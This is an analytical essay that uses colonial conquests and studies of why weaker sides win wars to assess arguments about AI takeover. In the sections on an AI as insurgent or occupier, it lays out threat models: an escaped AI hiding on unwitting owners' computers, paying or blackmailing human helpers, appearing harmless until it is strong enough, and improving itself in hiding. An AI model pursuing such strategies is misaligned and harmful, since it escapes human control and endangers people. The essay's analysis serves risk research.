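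This reply preserves much of the chimpanzee argument. If humans dominate because they share and accumulate knowledge, a system that does both much better could gain a large advantage without being much cleverer than a person. However, what an AI learns on the job often exists only in its notes or its current conversation, so other copies benefit only if someone passes it on or uses it in training. Identical copies may also explore less than the same number of different people. In the totem-pole experiment, an average of five out of six group members made at least one discovery new to their group, whereas copies of one model might tend to try the same things. Developers could reduce this problem by giving the copies different instructions or training.

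Written records also leave out some cultural knowledge. Some of it is sensory, such as how a seal's breathing hole smells when it is still in use. Some of it is remembered rather than written down. According to Clarke, people on Cooper Creek kept ecological knowledge in songs, and in severe droughts they relied on what older people remembered about where to find food and water. A writer might also easily leave out steps whose purpose nobody knows. An account of nardoo preparation published in 1894 describes pounding, kneading and baking but not the sluicing that Clarke includes. A reader can't tell whether those cooks skipped that step or the observer missed it.

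Other knowledge is true only in one place for a short time, such as which waterhole is full this month or which technician in a data centre ignores alarms. An AI could get this knowledge the way Amundsen did, by finding people who have it and getting them to share it. But copying what it learned would help much less than usual, because a copy of the AI in Greenland has no use for a list of waterholes on Cooper Creek.

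## How far technology carried European conquest

European settlers took over the land around Cooper Creek even though its people knew far better how to live there. By then, small European forces had been conquering much larger populations for more than 300 years. In a 2020 post for the research project AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that the most famous of these conquests are precedents for AI takeover. He thinks they show that a small group with only somewhat better technology and strategy can quickly take over a large region, even if the group knows little about the region and is fighting internally. He was responding to people who thought an AI would have to be stronger than the rest of the world combined to take over.

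| Commander | Force | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, Mexico | About 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons in 1519 | The Aztec empire, with several million people | Took the capital in 1521 |
| Francisco Pizarro, Peru | 168 soldiers in 1532 | The Inca empire, which was larger still | Captured the emperor in 1532; Spanish control complete by 1572 |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, Indian Ocean | Usually about 1,000 Europeans | Port cities and the empires behind them | Held a chain of ports by 1513 |

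Cortés began his campaign against an empire of millions with 500 men, but by the time he won, Spaniards made up only about 1% of his army. On the way to Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, he gained allies who resented Aztec rule, and once there he took the emperor hostage. When a Spanish force twice the size of his own came to arrest him, he defeated it and added the survivors to his army. The Aztecs drove him out of the city in 1520, but he returned the next year with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with these allies and took control of the whole region.

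Pizarro started without allies. According to Hoffman's *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, Pizarro's men surprised an imperial bodyguard of 5,000 to 6,000 and captured the emperor, Atahualpa. Pizarro collected a ransom of 13 tons of silver and more than 6 tons of gold, then executed him. When the Incas rebelled in 1536, 190 Spaniards and their native allies held the city of Cuzco for a year against an army of over 100,000. Albuquerque's men took the port of Malacca while outnumbered nearly 20 to 1, using pikes to turn back war elephants.

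Kokotajlo doubts that technology alone explains these results. He thinks that if Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it and gone home, they would not have conquered Mexico, although they would have known the country much better. He suggests that the Europeans also had more "strategic and diplomatic cunning". They judged well whom to ally with and which promises they could break, while their opponents often misjudged them. He attributes this to experience. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent generations building forts around Africa.

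This explanation makes the conquest a less direct precedent for AI takeover, because it doesn't depend on Cortés being more intelligent than the Aztec emperor. Kokotajlo admits that no AI would have experience of taking over the world, but suggests that greater intelligence might have the same benefits. The role of allies is easier to apply to AI. He imagines a war between people who have AI advisers and people who don't, in which the first group wins and the advisers end up in charge.

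The military historian Bret Devereaux disputes that the Spanish advantage was modest. On his blog, *Collections*, Devereaux (2021) argues that Native American armies were thousands of years behind those of the Old World's farming societies in military technology, though often not in other technologies. He thinks that any one of steel, horses, ocean-going ships, disciplined formations or disease would probably have been enough. Most of these were old inventions, so a Roman legion that could cross the Atlantic would have had many of the same advantages. If Devereaux is right, Mexico and Peru show what a small force can do with a very large military advantage, and only Albuquerque's campaign is left as evidence of what it can do with a small advantage.

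### Smallpox and the fall of two empires

Other critics of Kokotajlo's argument attributed the conquests mostly to disease. Smallpox and other Old World diseases killed enormous numbers of Native Americans, who had no immunity to them. On this view, the lesson for AI is about engineered pandemics and has little to do with cunning.

Kokotajlo replied that disease did not help Albuquerque, and that Cortés had made a lot of progress before smallpox arrived. He added that 500 men facing five million people are outnumbered 10,000 to 1, and would still be outnumbered 1,000 to 1 if disease killed 90% of those people, so something else must explain the victory. One critic answered that a society that loses 90% of its people keeps less than 10% of its strength, because its chain of command collapses. Kokotajlo temporarily qualified his conclusion with "in times of chaos & disruption, at least", but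 removed the qualification after reading several long histories.

Hoffman's account partly supports each side. Smallpox seems to have struck Tenochtitlan at the end of 1520, months before the city fell. It killed the Aztec ruler, and his inexperienced successor had to face Cortés before he could consolidate his authority. It also killed Cortés's allies, but he replaced their dead leaders with men loyal to him. Enough Aztec warriors still survived to hold out through a three-month siege. In Peru, an epidemic killed the previous emperor and helped start a civil war that ended just as Pizarro arrived, although Hoffman reports doubts that this epidemic was smallpox.

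Disease therefore made the conquests easier but did not decide the battles, and it probably mattered more afterwards. Kokotajlo accepts that later epidemics reduced the native population until it could not compete with the influx of settlers. Hoffman adds that the conquest itself kept the population from recovering, because people fled the fighting and the Spanish forced survivors to work away from their families.

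Immunity can't explain why the conquerors were European, either. People in China, India and the Middle East had lived with the same diseases, so an army from any of those places would have had the same protection in Mexico.

### The same ships in two seas

Another way to test Kokotajlo's argument is to look at places where the same Europeans did badly. The historian Daniel Headrick argued in a 1981 book that steam engines, better firearms and medical advances played a major part in Europe's nineteenth-century conquests. He then asked whether technology also explained conquests at other times, and concluded in *Power over Peoples* (Headrick 2010) that greater power over nature does not necessarily bring power over people. Its publisher, Princeton University Press, gives two reasons: a technology "only delivers results in a specific environment", and the society under attack may respond in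 unexpected ways.

The Indian Ocean suited the Portuguese. As Headrick's first chapter explains, its monsoon winds blow one way for part of the year and the other way for the rest. Merchants unloaded at ports such as Malacca, Calicut and Hormuz rather than wait for the wind to change, and other ships carried the goods onward. Anyone who held a few of these ports could interfere with much of the ocean's trade. Local ships, called dhows, had planks sewn together with coconut fibre, which made them cheap and easy to repair but was not strong enough for ships of more than about 200 tons. Naval battles had been rare there before the Portuguese came, and Devereaux says no other ships in the region could match Portuguese warships.

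Albuquerque wanted to block the Red Sea route that carried spices to Egypt. In 1513 he failed to take Aden, the port near the sea's entrance, although Kokotajlo writes that he had completed his plan by that year. Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, lists another Portuguese failure at Jiddah, further up the Red Sea, in 1517.

*The Portuguese in the Sea of Oman*, a collection of translated documents, includes a letter from a man who sailed to Jiddah with a Portuguese fleet. The fleet was short of drinking water. It entered by a narrow, shallow channel and had to anchor a league and a half (several kilometres) from the city, far out of gun range. The Turks had fifteen galleys on the beach and two more afloat. These had oars and could float in shallow water, so they could move where the Portuguese ships could not. Another account in the collection describes a fleet reaching the mouth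 of the Red Sea with many of its ships almost out of drinking water.

The Portuguese could use their guns and choose where to fight in the open ocean, but shallow water and a dry coast took away much of that advantage in the Red Sea. The Ottomans soon weakened the Portuguese position further by occupying Aden in 1538, and *A Note on Portuguese Reactions to the Revival of the Red Sea* (2009) says that the spice trade through the Red Sea revived shortly afterwards.

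The environment doesn't fully explain the Portuguese failure at Aden, though. The Portuguese got close enough to storm the walls, but their ladders broke under the weight of the men. They were also short of soldiers. In a letter to his king about the expedition, Albuquerque wrote that he had 1,700 men in all, and mentioned garrisons of 400 at Goa and 80 each at Cochin and Cannanore. With stronger ladders or another thousand men, he might have taken Aden, although he might not have been able to hold it.

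### Empires with a capital and a people without one

Spanish horsemen could ride down foot soldiers on open ground, and Hoffman considers their swords and lances Pizarro's greatest advantage. Horses were much less useful at Tenochtitlan, which stood on an island in a lake. The only ways in on foot were narrow causeways, where archers in canoes could shoot at attackers from both sides and defenders could remove the bridges. Cortés built thirteen small armed galleys, which drove off the canoes.

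During the rebellion of 1536, the Incas wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements by trapping them in mountain gorges, where horses could not charge, and rolling boulders down on them. But when an Inca army came down to attack Lima on the flat coast, Spanish cavalry broke it and killed its commander. The same two sides fought with the same weapons in both places, and the main difference was the terrain.

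In southern Chile the Spanish fared much worse. The Mapuche, who lived there, killed the Spanish governor Pedro de Valdivia in 1553. One of their leaders, Lautaro, had been Valdivia's servant and knew how the Spanish fought. The Mapuche used long pikes, learned to ride captured horses, and chose to fight on broken or wooded ground. In an uprising that began in 1598, they forced the Spanish out of their mainland towns south of the Biobío River. Most of that land stayed independent until the Chilean army occupied it in the 1880s.

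The most important difference from Peru was probably political. Atahualpa's subjects were used to obeying one man, so Pizarro could give orders through him. The Mapuche had no emperor to capture and no capital to occupy, and a treaty with one group did not bind the others. Hennessy, a historian writing for the British Academy, finds that across the Americas centralised farming empires fell quickly, while nomadic hunters and the peoples of the jungle remained unconquered for centuries. The Mapuche don't quite fit his description, because they farmed but had no central government.

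Spain also had less reason to keep trying, since southern Chile had nothing comparable to Peru's silver. It is therefore hard to say how much of Spain's failure was due to the way the Mapuche fought and how much to the small reward for beating them. Either explanation is a reason not to treat the conquests of Mexico and Peru as typical.

Chile also bears on Kokotajlo's thought experiment about 500 local warriors. Lautaro's case shows how quickly someone with local knowledge could learn what made the Spanish dangerous, though he did not set out to build an empire. Surprise and experience had helped Cortés and Pizarro, but those advantages wore off.

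### Africa before and after quinine

Disease helped Europeans in the Americas but killed them in tropical Africa, where malaria and yellow fever were common and Europeans had no resistance to either. The Portuguese reached West Africa decades before Columbus crossed the Atlantic, with weapons much like those of the Spaniards in Mexico. They founded forts and a few colonies but conquered no state comparable to the Inca empire. Headrick considers technology a poor explanation for this failure and the disease environment a better one.

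Steamboats let Europeans travel up African rivers against the current, but they also needed protection from malaria. When the merchant Macgregor Laird took two steamboats up the Niger in 1832, only nine of the 48 Europeans on the expedition survived. When the naval surgeon William Baikie took another up the river in 1854, he had his dozen or so Europeans take quinine regularly to prevent malaria, and all of them came back. One voyage with so few people is weak evidence, but later travellers and armies who used quinine also had much lower death rates. European governments claimed almost all of Africa between about 1880 and 1914, by which time they also had rapid-firing rifles and machine guns.

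Africa is the best of the three comparisons because the continent stayed the same while the technology changed. With the Red Sea and Chile, a historian could look back and blame the failure on some feature of the place. But if disease was the main barrier in Africa, conquest should have become easier once Europeans could survive there, and it did. This is only a partial check, because better guns arrived at about the same time. A Clio-online review of Headrick's book describes steam, medicine and weapons as necessary but not sufficient for Western success.

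Kokotajlo has a reasonable reply to the African case. If disease kept Europeans out, Africa is not an example of better technology and cunning losing to local armies. But someone planning a conquest needs to know whether it will succeed, and a general advantage in fighting did not help an army dying of fever.

The comparison also shows that the effect of disease varied by region, so listing it as a single European advantage would be misleading. Resistance to smallpox helped Europeans greatly in Mexico, but it gave them no advantage in India and no protection against malaria on the Niger.

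Clio-online's reviewer finds errors in Headrick's chapters on the Americas and thinks he overlooks the effect of disease on the Spaniards and their allies. Werntz, in *When Technologies Take on a Life of Their Own*, thinks Headrick stretches his argument by treating disease as a kind of technology. These objections do little to weaken his main claim. The Clio-online reviewer still agrees that simple technologies often beat more complex ones, and considers winds and currents more important than technology to European long-distance trade and empire.

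### Did Europeans have a military advantage?

Headrick and Kokotajlo both assume that Europeans had some advantage to lose. The political scientist J. C. Sharman doubts that they had a general one before the nineteenth century. According to a summary of his *Empires of the Weak* (2019) in Arab News' *What We Are Reading Today*, he thinks three things explain European expansion up to the late eighteenth century better than military superiority does: European deference to strong states in Asia and Africa, disease in the Americas, and control of the sea, which Europeans won by default because most local rulers cared little about it.

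*Myths of military revolution*, an article by Sharman, argues that the military innovations usually credited for European conquest were absent from European expeditions overseas. The usual view is that constant warfare at home gave Europeans better guns, drill and fortresses, which they used to conquer the world. But armies in Europe relied on large formations of musketeers firing in volleys, protected by pikemen, while the expeditions were tiny and depended on local allies. In Asia, Europeans usually needed a ruler's permission to trade, and they kept it by being useful and respectful. Kinkel, reviewing Sharman's book for Times Higher Education, concludes from it that Europeans could dictate terms by force only for a relatively brief period.

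Part of this disagreement is about what counts as technology. Hoffman includes training, supply and organisation as well as weapons, and compares leaving out the first three to judging computers by hardware alone. By that definition, the discipline of Pizarro's men was part of their technology. Sharman agrees that organisation and planning mattered, but does not think they amounted to the military revolution that others describe.

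Sharman's case is strongest on land in Asia, where for about 250 years Europeans held little more than forts and trading posts, and weakest at sea. Portuguese fortresses, for example, held out against very large forces as long as ships could supply them. In 1568 the one at Malacca survived a siege by an army that outnumbered the Portuguese and their allies 10 to 1. Sharman is probably right that many Asian rulers did not think the sea was worth fighting over, since most of their revenue came from land. But the Ottomans did fight for it and still could not drive the Portuguese from the Indian Ocean.

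The idea of winning by default may be the most useful part of Sharman's argument for thinking about AI. A newcomer doesn't have to be stronger overall if its rivals neglect an environment in which it is strong. The Mughal emperors of India could tolerate Portuguese ships because the ships did not threaten their hold on the land. This toleration hurt them only much later, when the British East India Company gained control of Bengal with money and troops it had built up through trade. Headrick attributes the British conquest of India to better tactics and organisation rather than better weapons.

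### Which conquests to count

Kokotajlo expected readers to accuse him of choosing his cases to fit his conclusion. He answered that three such successes from one small region in one short period could not be a coincidence. He also said that the conquistadors had few failures to weigh against these successes, since the Aztec and Inca empires were the largest in the Americas and there was only one Indian Ocean for the Portuguese to try to conquer. As further evidence, he said that he had predicted a third case and then found Albuquerque, whom he had not heard of before.

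That prediction was a test of sorts, but a search for successful conquerors leaves out the many who failed. Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the force that Cortés defeated in 1520, took about 300 men to conquer Florida in 1528, and four of them survived. The failures at Aden and Jiddah and in southern Chile are other examples. If Hennessy is right, choosing the two largest empires also selects the places where Spanish methods worked best, because the central government that made those empires large also made them easy to seize from the top.

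The failures don't refute Kokotajlo's stated conclusion, which is only that such conquests are "occasionally possible". One clear success is enough for that, and he has at least two. But the failures do matter for estimating how likely such an attempt is to succeed. Three successes would make the next attempt look almost certain to succeed if there had been only three attempts, but unlikely to succeed if there had been thirty.

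Attempts that are each unlikely to succeed can still be dangerous when there are many of them. If each of 20 independent attempts had a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Spain could keep sending expeditions after many had failed, because disasters like Narváez's in Florida did not endanger Spain itself. Attempts by AI systems would not be independent, because each one that people caught would probably make the next one harder.

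### Barriers that later fell

The limits that Headrick describes were real, but many of them did not last.

| Where Europeans struggled | What stopped them | What later changed |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow seas and rivers in Asia | Deep-water sailing ships could not go where galleys could | Steam gunboats, from about 1840 |
| Southern Chile and the American grasslands | No central ruler to capture, and opponents on horseback | Rapid-firing rifles, with railways and telegraphs to move and direct troops |
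| Tropical Africa | Malaria and other diseases | Quinine, along with steamboats and better guns |

By one widely used estimate, Europeans controlled or had once controlled 35% of the world's land in 1800 and 84.4% in 1914. Hoffman recalculated both figures and also found a large increase, from between 36% and 51% in 1800 to between 83% and 84.4% in 1914. The 1800 range is wide because the figure depends on how much of the land Europeans claimed was really under their control.

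An environment that protects the weaker side today may therefore stop protecting it once the stronger side invents a way to overcome it. In these cases that took a long time. The Portuguese were sailing along the coast of tropical Africa by the middle of the fifteenth century, but Europeans did not conquer most of the interior until the end of the nineteenth. People who expect AI to speed up research would expect a much shorter delay, although Grace's point that thinking isn't the main bottleneck in medicine applies here too. Quinine, for example, comes from the bark of an Andean tree, and Europeans had used the bark against fevers for two centuries before they learned how to keep expeditions alive with quinine.

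The weaker side can use the extra time too. Japan had followed events abroad through Dutch and Chinese traders before American warships arrived in 1853, and it then built a modern army and navy. Ethiopia bought modern rifles and defeated an Italian invasion in 1896. But Headrick notes that most attempts to copy Western technology failed. The societies he finds most interesting resisted with simple or local methods instead of copying it. After the Second World War, that kind of resistance defeated France, the United States and the Soviet Union, even though each controlled the air.

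## Why stronger sides lose wars

The French, American and Soviet defeats after the Second World War were part of a longer trend. Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, studied about 200 wars since 1800 in which one side had far more material power than the other. The stronger side won most of them, but it won a smaller share in each half-century than in the one before.

To measure power, he multiplied each side's population by the size of its armed forces. He then halved the stronger side's total, because great powers usually have commitments elsewhere, and kept the war if the result was still at least five times the weaker side's. When American combat troops went to Vietnam in 1965, the United States had 194 million people and 2.5 million in its armed forces, while North Vietnam had 19 million and 256,000. Half of 194 × 2.5 is 242.5, and 19 × 0.256 is about 4.9, so the ratio was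 about 50 to 1. Because the measure multiplies two quantities, a country can meet the five-to-one threshold with only 3.2 times as many people and 3.2 times as many soldiers as its opponent (3.2 × 3.2 ÷ 2 ≈ 5.1).

The book version of *How the Weak Win Wars* gives these results.

| Period | Wars | Strong side's share of victories |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–49 | 34 | 88.2% |
| 1850–99 | 78 | 79.5% |
| 1900–49 | 43 | 65.1% |
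| 1950–99 | 43 | 48.8% |

The measure leaves out technology, which produces some odd results. The Second Opium War, in which Britain and France forced their terms on China, counts as a defeat for the strong side, presumably because of China's large population. Israel's victory in the Six-Day War of 1967 also counts as a win for the weak side. Stalemates and unfinished wars count as defeats for the strong side, which lowers its share of victories. On the other hand, the table leaves out the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq that had only just begun, but the book's overall figure of 71.5% works out only if both count as victories for the strong side, although the Taliban retook Afghanistan in 2021.

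### Direct and indirect strategies

Arreguín-Toft explains the upsets by how the two sides' strategies interact. A side using a direct strategy tries to destroy the enemy's ability to fight, usually by defeating its army, while a side using an indirect strategy tries to destroy the enemy's will to fight. The weak side does this through guerrilla war, and the strong side through what he calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, for example by murdering civilians or bombing cities when this has no military value.

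| Strong side | Weak side | Expected winner | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attack | Direct defence | Strong | The larger army meets the smaller one in battle |
| Direct attack | Guerrilla war | Weak | The guerrillas avoid battle and the war drags on |
| Barbarism | Direct defence | Weak | Bombing takes a long time and tends to stiffen resistance |
| Barbarism | Guerrilla war | Strong | The attacker destroys the guerrillas' hiding places and support |

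The strong side should win when both sides use the same approach, and the weak side should win when they use opposite ones. Opposite approaches favor the weak side mostly because they prolong the war. A government with an enormous advantage expects to win quickly and tells its public so. When the enemy avoids open battle, a war expected to take months takes years. The government can send more troops, and so spend more money and lose more lives, or it can carry on as before and look incompetent. Eventually voters or rival politicians may force it to stop, even if its army has not lost.

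Guerrillas can cause this delay only if they have somewhere to hide and people to help them. Their sanctuary can be physical, such as mountains, swamps or thick forest, or political, such as a friendly neighbour's territory. The population provides food, information and recruits but gets little protection in return, because guerrillas who avoid battle cannot defend their own farms and families. Guerrilla war therefore depends on the enemy showing some restraint.

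The Boers of southern Africa misjudged British restraint in 1900. After the British captured one of their capitals, Boer commanders were closely divided over whether to go on fighting, and faith in British civility helped persuade them to continue as guerrillas. As many as 28,000 Boer women and children then died in British concentration camps. A strong side can also destroy the terrain that shelters guerrillas. In the Caucasus, the Murids used the beech forests of Chechnya to ambush Russian columns for decades. The Russians cut down so much of the forest that by 1859 they could bring up heavy artillery and destroy the mountain forts, and resistance soon collapsed.

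### How much strategy explains

In the 2001 article, strong sides won 76% of the wars in which both sides used the same approach, while weak sides won 63% of the wars in which they used opposite approaches. Wars with opposite approaches also lasted longer, averaging 4.86 years compared with 2.69. Both results fit the theory, and the difference in win rates is unlikely to be due to chance.

But the 63% comes from only 22 wars, of which weak sides won 14. According to the article's appendix, weak sides won or at least held out in more than twice as many wars, about 35, when both sides used the same approach. Japan's victory over Russia in 1905 is one example. A mismatch of strategies improves a weak side's chances, but most weak sides that succeeded did so without one.

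Mismatched strategies also explain little of the decline in strong sides' victories. Wars with opposite approaches rose from 5.9% of the total in 1800–49 to 22.2% in 1950–98. If strong sides had always won 76% of wars with matching approaches and 37% of wars with opposite ones, this rise would have reduced their overall share of victories by about 6 percentage points. Their share actually fell by 39 points, so something else must have made strong sides less successful, even when the strategies matched.

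How the wars were coded adds to the uncertainty. The article's notes describe the American war in Vietnam as a case of opposite approaches, but its appendix lists it under the same approach, along with Algeria and the Soviet war in Afghanistan, two of the best-known guerrilla victories. Those two may be there because the French and Soviet armies treated civilians so brutally that their strategies counted as indirect, like the guerrillas'. If so, both wars are counterexamples to the claim that barbarism beats guerrillas. If all three wars belong under opposite approaches, the weak sides' record there rises to 17 wins in 25 wars, or 68%.

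In *How the Strong Lose Wars*, Cianciara finds the definition of barbarism confusing and inconsistent. He also asks why strong sides keep choosing the wrong strategy, since a weak side's choice is usually easy to predict from its resources. Arreguín-Toft's partial answer is that armies cannot quickly change what they are trained and equipped to do. The United States had reasonably given priority to preparing its forces for a tank war against the Soviet Union in Europe, but this left them badly suited to Vietnam. If strategy depends on an army's equipment, the terrain and the government at home, however, some of its apparent effect may be due to those factors.

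### Unequal resolve

An older explanation is that the weak side cares more. Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, points out that the Vietnamese and Algerians could never have invaded the United States or France. The war was total for them, because they were fighting an occupier in their own country, but limited for the occupier, whose government had other priorities. At the war's peak, American troops in Vietnam made up only about a quarter of 1% of the American population. The United States could have sent many more, but only by raising taxes and drafting more people for a war that few voters thought their survival depended on.

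So insurgents needed to make it politically impossible for the enemy's government to replace its army, not to destroy the army itself. Henry Kissinger summed up the logic in 1969: "The guerrilla wins if he does not lose." The French held Indochina for more than 60 years with about 15,000 locally based troops, then lost it in 1954 with nearly 200,000. Their final defeat at Dien Bien Phu involved only 3% of their forces in Indochina. The Tet offensive of 1968 went badly for the Vietnamese communists on the battlefield, but it turned American politics against the war.

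In Vietnam, the decisive environment was American politics. The United States won most of the large battles, and its programme of killing and capturing Viet Cong leaders did serious damage. Arreguín-Toft thinks that American forces had defeated the North militarily by 1969. But the United States could not turn these successes into a lasting settlement, and the North was able to use a battle it had lost to put pressure on Washington.

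But unequal resolve does not explain everything. Cianciara gives the example of Georgia, which lost quickly when Russia attacked it in 2008 even though its survival was in danger. Strong states also sometimes care a great deal about distant wars, as the United States did once it believed that its credibility depended on South Vietnam. Arreguín-Toft therefore treats the strong side's lack of resolve as the last step in his theory, where it matters only if the war takes much longer than expected. A weak side that meets the invader in open battle rarely lasts that long. This seems the best way to combine the two explanations, although the weaknesses in his data affect it too.

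Mack argued that dictatorships can also lose in this way, and gave the example of Portugal, which was fighting to keep its African colonies. The Portuguese could not protest freely, but members of the ruling elite disagreed about whether the wars were worth fighting, and many young people emigrated. In 1974, shortly after he finished the article, Portuguese officers overthrew the government, and the colonies soon became independent.

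### Finding the enemy

Another explanation is that the stronger side knows too little about the local population. Lyall and Wilson (2009), in *Rage Against the Machines*, argue that states began losing to insurgents mainly because their armies became mechanised after the First World War. Soldiers who drive through a village in armoured vehicles learn less about its people than soldiers who walk through every day, so they find it harder to tell insurgents from everyone else and may punish the wrong people. In data on 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005, more mechanised armies were more likely to lose.

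Mechanisation spread during the same decades as nationalism, modern small arms and opposition to colonial rule, so their effects are hard to separate. Comparing units within one war avoids some of this difficulty. Van Wie and Jacob Walden compared American and British units in Iraq that had different equipment. They conclude that both the number of vehicles and the way commanders use their forces matter.

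In *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War*, Fearon and Laitin (2003) studied 127 civil wars between 1945 and 1999. These wars killed about 16 million people and had a median length of about six years, compared with less than three months for wars between states. Many of the rebel forces had only a few hundred or a few thousand active fighters. Their survival depended on hiding, because even a poor government could have destroyed them fairly easily if it had known who and where they were.

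This helps explain why civil war was more likely in countries with rough terrain, and in poor, unstable or populous ones. Fearon and Laitin measured terrain by the share of a country that is mountainous. They admit that this measure misses swamps and jungles, and ignores whether anyone lives near the mountains. Bleaney and Dimico, in *Incidence, Onset and Duration of Civil Wars*, find that mountains matter under several different rules for deciding what counts as a civil war. But Fearon and Laitin studied where wars begin rather than who wins them, so their results are only indirect evidence that sanctuary matters.

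Wealth appears to matter more than mountains. The richest fifth of countries were practically immune to civil war, however diverse their populations. Fearon and Laitin think this is mainly because rich states have better police and armies, and roads that reach the countryside. A sanctuary protects insurgents only from an opponent that cannot reach or watch it, so Switzerland's mountains would give them little protection from the Swiss police.

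Fearon and Laitin also doubt that guerrillas need the population's willing support. People only have to keep quiet, and rebels who know what is happening in every village can threaten anyone who talks. Threatening informers is easier in the countryside than in a city, where they can stay anonymous.

### If an AI were the insurgent

At the start of a takeover attempt, humans would have the armies and most other material power, so the AI would be the weaker side. The record of weaker sides winning wars should worry people at first, because it suggests that having all the soldiers may not be enough to win.

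An AI that had escaped its developer's control would, like a guerrilla, need a sanctuary and people to help it. Its sanctuary might be computers whose owners did not know what was running on them, or a country that refused to help shut it down. The AI would need people to pay bills and repair hardware, but if Fearon and Laitin are right, they would not have to sympathise with it. Money or blackmail could be enough. Software can move to another continent in minutes, which no guerrilla can do, but a powerful model needs a lot of specialised hardware and electricity, which are harder to hide than a guerrilla's weapons.

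If Mack's argument applies here, fighting the AI would be a limited war for people who thought it was only a nuisance. Shutting down every suspicious data centre would interrupt services that hospitals and businesses rely on, and voters might prefer to put up with some fraud and hacking. If people believed their survival was at stake, they would probably accept much greater sacrifices, as the British did in the Second World War. An AI would therefore have a strong reason to look harmless for as long as possible.

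To take control, however, an AI would have to do more than survive. Most of Mack's insurgents won when a foreign power decided to withdraw, and humanity has nowhere to withdraw to. The better precedents for an AI are the insurgents who overthrew governments that also had nowhere to withdraw to, as Mao's did in China and Fidel Castro's did in Cuba. They used their time in hiding to gain supporters and build up forces until they could defeat the government openly. An AI might gain even more from a few years in hiding if it could improve itself, or if people came to depend more heavily on AI in the meantime.

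### If an AI were the occupier

Suppose instead that AI systems already held most of the world's material power and humans were resisting them. In Vietnam and Afghanistan, the weaker side won mainly because the stronger side lost the will to continue. People who hope that humans could win against AI often have those wars in mind, but an AI might not lose the will to fight. It would have no voters or conscripts, and its losses would be machines it could replace rather than soldiers with families.

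An AI might still give up. In Mack's account, limited wars become unpopular because they use resources that people want for other things, and an AI could have other uses for its resources too. If several AI systems shared power, they might disagree about whether a war was worth fighting, as the Portuguese elite did. An AI might then decide that driving the last humans out of the mountains would waste electricity. Those humans would survive, but they would have no real say over the world's future.

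An AI would also be less able to withdraw than France or the United States was. Cianciara excludes civil wars from his study partly because governments are reluctant to give up when their own territory is at stake. Russia, for example, fought a second war in Chechnya after failing to win the first. An AI whose power stations were within reach of human saboteurs would have a similar reason to keep fighting.

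The AI's aims would also matter. According to Cianciara, strong states tend to lose when they try to change the weak side's political, economic or social system, and to win when they want something narrower. NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 to make it withdraw its forces from Kosovo, and succeeded without having to govern the country. The United States and its allies tried to build a new state in Afghanistan and failed. His evidence is thin, since he found only seven relevant asymmetric wars between 1990 and 2008, and more ambitious aims unsurprisingly fail more often. Even so, in many takeover scenarios the AI wants energy, minerals and no interference, so it would not need to win anyone's loyalty or hold elections.

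Guerrillas also depend on their enemy's restraint, which an AI that did not care whether people lived would not show. Arreguín-Toft argues that brutality can defeat guerrillas but backfires if the attacker wants lasting political control, as France found after using torture to win the Battle of Algiers. That risk would restrain an AI that needed people to work for it, but not one that wanted only the land they lived on. Guerrilla war against the second kind of AI could be ruinous.

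Information could favour either side. An army of machines would be fully mechanised, so by Lyall and Wilson's argument it might be bad at telling fighters from bystanders. But an AI could read messages, track phones and question thousands of people at once in their own languages. It might know more about the residents of a modern city than any occupying army ever has, though it would have much less information about a mountain village where people had thrown away their phones.

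The resisters' best chance might be to attack the AI's ability to fight instead of its will. Data centres, power lines and chip factories cannot be hidden, and an occupier has to guard all of them. Mack notes that an army spread out to hold territory is vulnerable everywhere, while one that concentrates its forces leaves other places unprotected. Strong countries usually solved this problem by sending more troops, which made the war less popular at home. An AI could build more guards without losing public support, but only if it controlled enough factories. If it still needed people to run them, those people could refuse.

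## How uneven the abilities of current AI models are

An AI occupier would need people only for the tasks it couldn't do itself. Current models do some tasks far better than others. In October 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of 50 research calculations in theoretical physics right, but it completed only about a fifth of a set of ordinary freelance projects to a professional standard. Yet a model that beats its rivals on one kind of test usually beats them on most others, so a single number summarises progress in AI surprisingly well. These findings are compatible because the single number compares models with one another, not one task with another or models with people.

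### How to find a general factor

Psychologists have known for more than a century that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. They describe this pattern with a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores. Researchers can look for a similar factor in AI models with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models.

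| | Mathematics | Coding | Running a shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 20 | 30 | 5 |
| Model 2 | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| Model 3 | 60 | 70 | 15 |
| Model 4 | 80 | 90 | 20 |

The analysis starts by subtracting the average of each column, which is 50 for mathematics, 60 for coding and 12.5 for running a shop. Model 4 is then 30 points above average in mathematics, 30 in coding and 7.5 in running a shop. Model 3 is above average by 10, 10 and 2.5, and the other two models are below average by matching amounts. The differences in every row have the ratio 4:4:1. The column averages, this ratio and one number for each model are therefore enough to reproduce the whole table, so the first component accounts for 100% of the variation.

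Model 4 would still go bankrupt running a shop. Subtracting each task's average score removes how badly the models do at that task overall and leaves only the differences between them. So a general factor can fit perfectly even if every model is very bad at one of the tasks. The factor also doesn't show how the models compare with people. Someone who scored 50, 40 and 90 would score lower than Model 4 on the first two tests and beat it by 70 points on the third.

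Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, applied the method to real scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing AI models. Its paper *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first component accounted for about half of the variation in scores. The benchmarks that contributed most to it covered science questions, mathematics, programming and games, and all of them had positive weights of similar size.

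The second component was barely larger than random data would produce. It had positive weights for office work and operating a computer, and negative weights for understanding videos and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all OpenAI models.

Epoch AI found the remaining components consistent with noise. Models may still have other special strengths, because a skill that only one benchmark tests would look much like noise in this kind of analysis.

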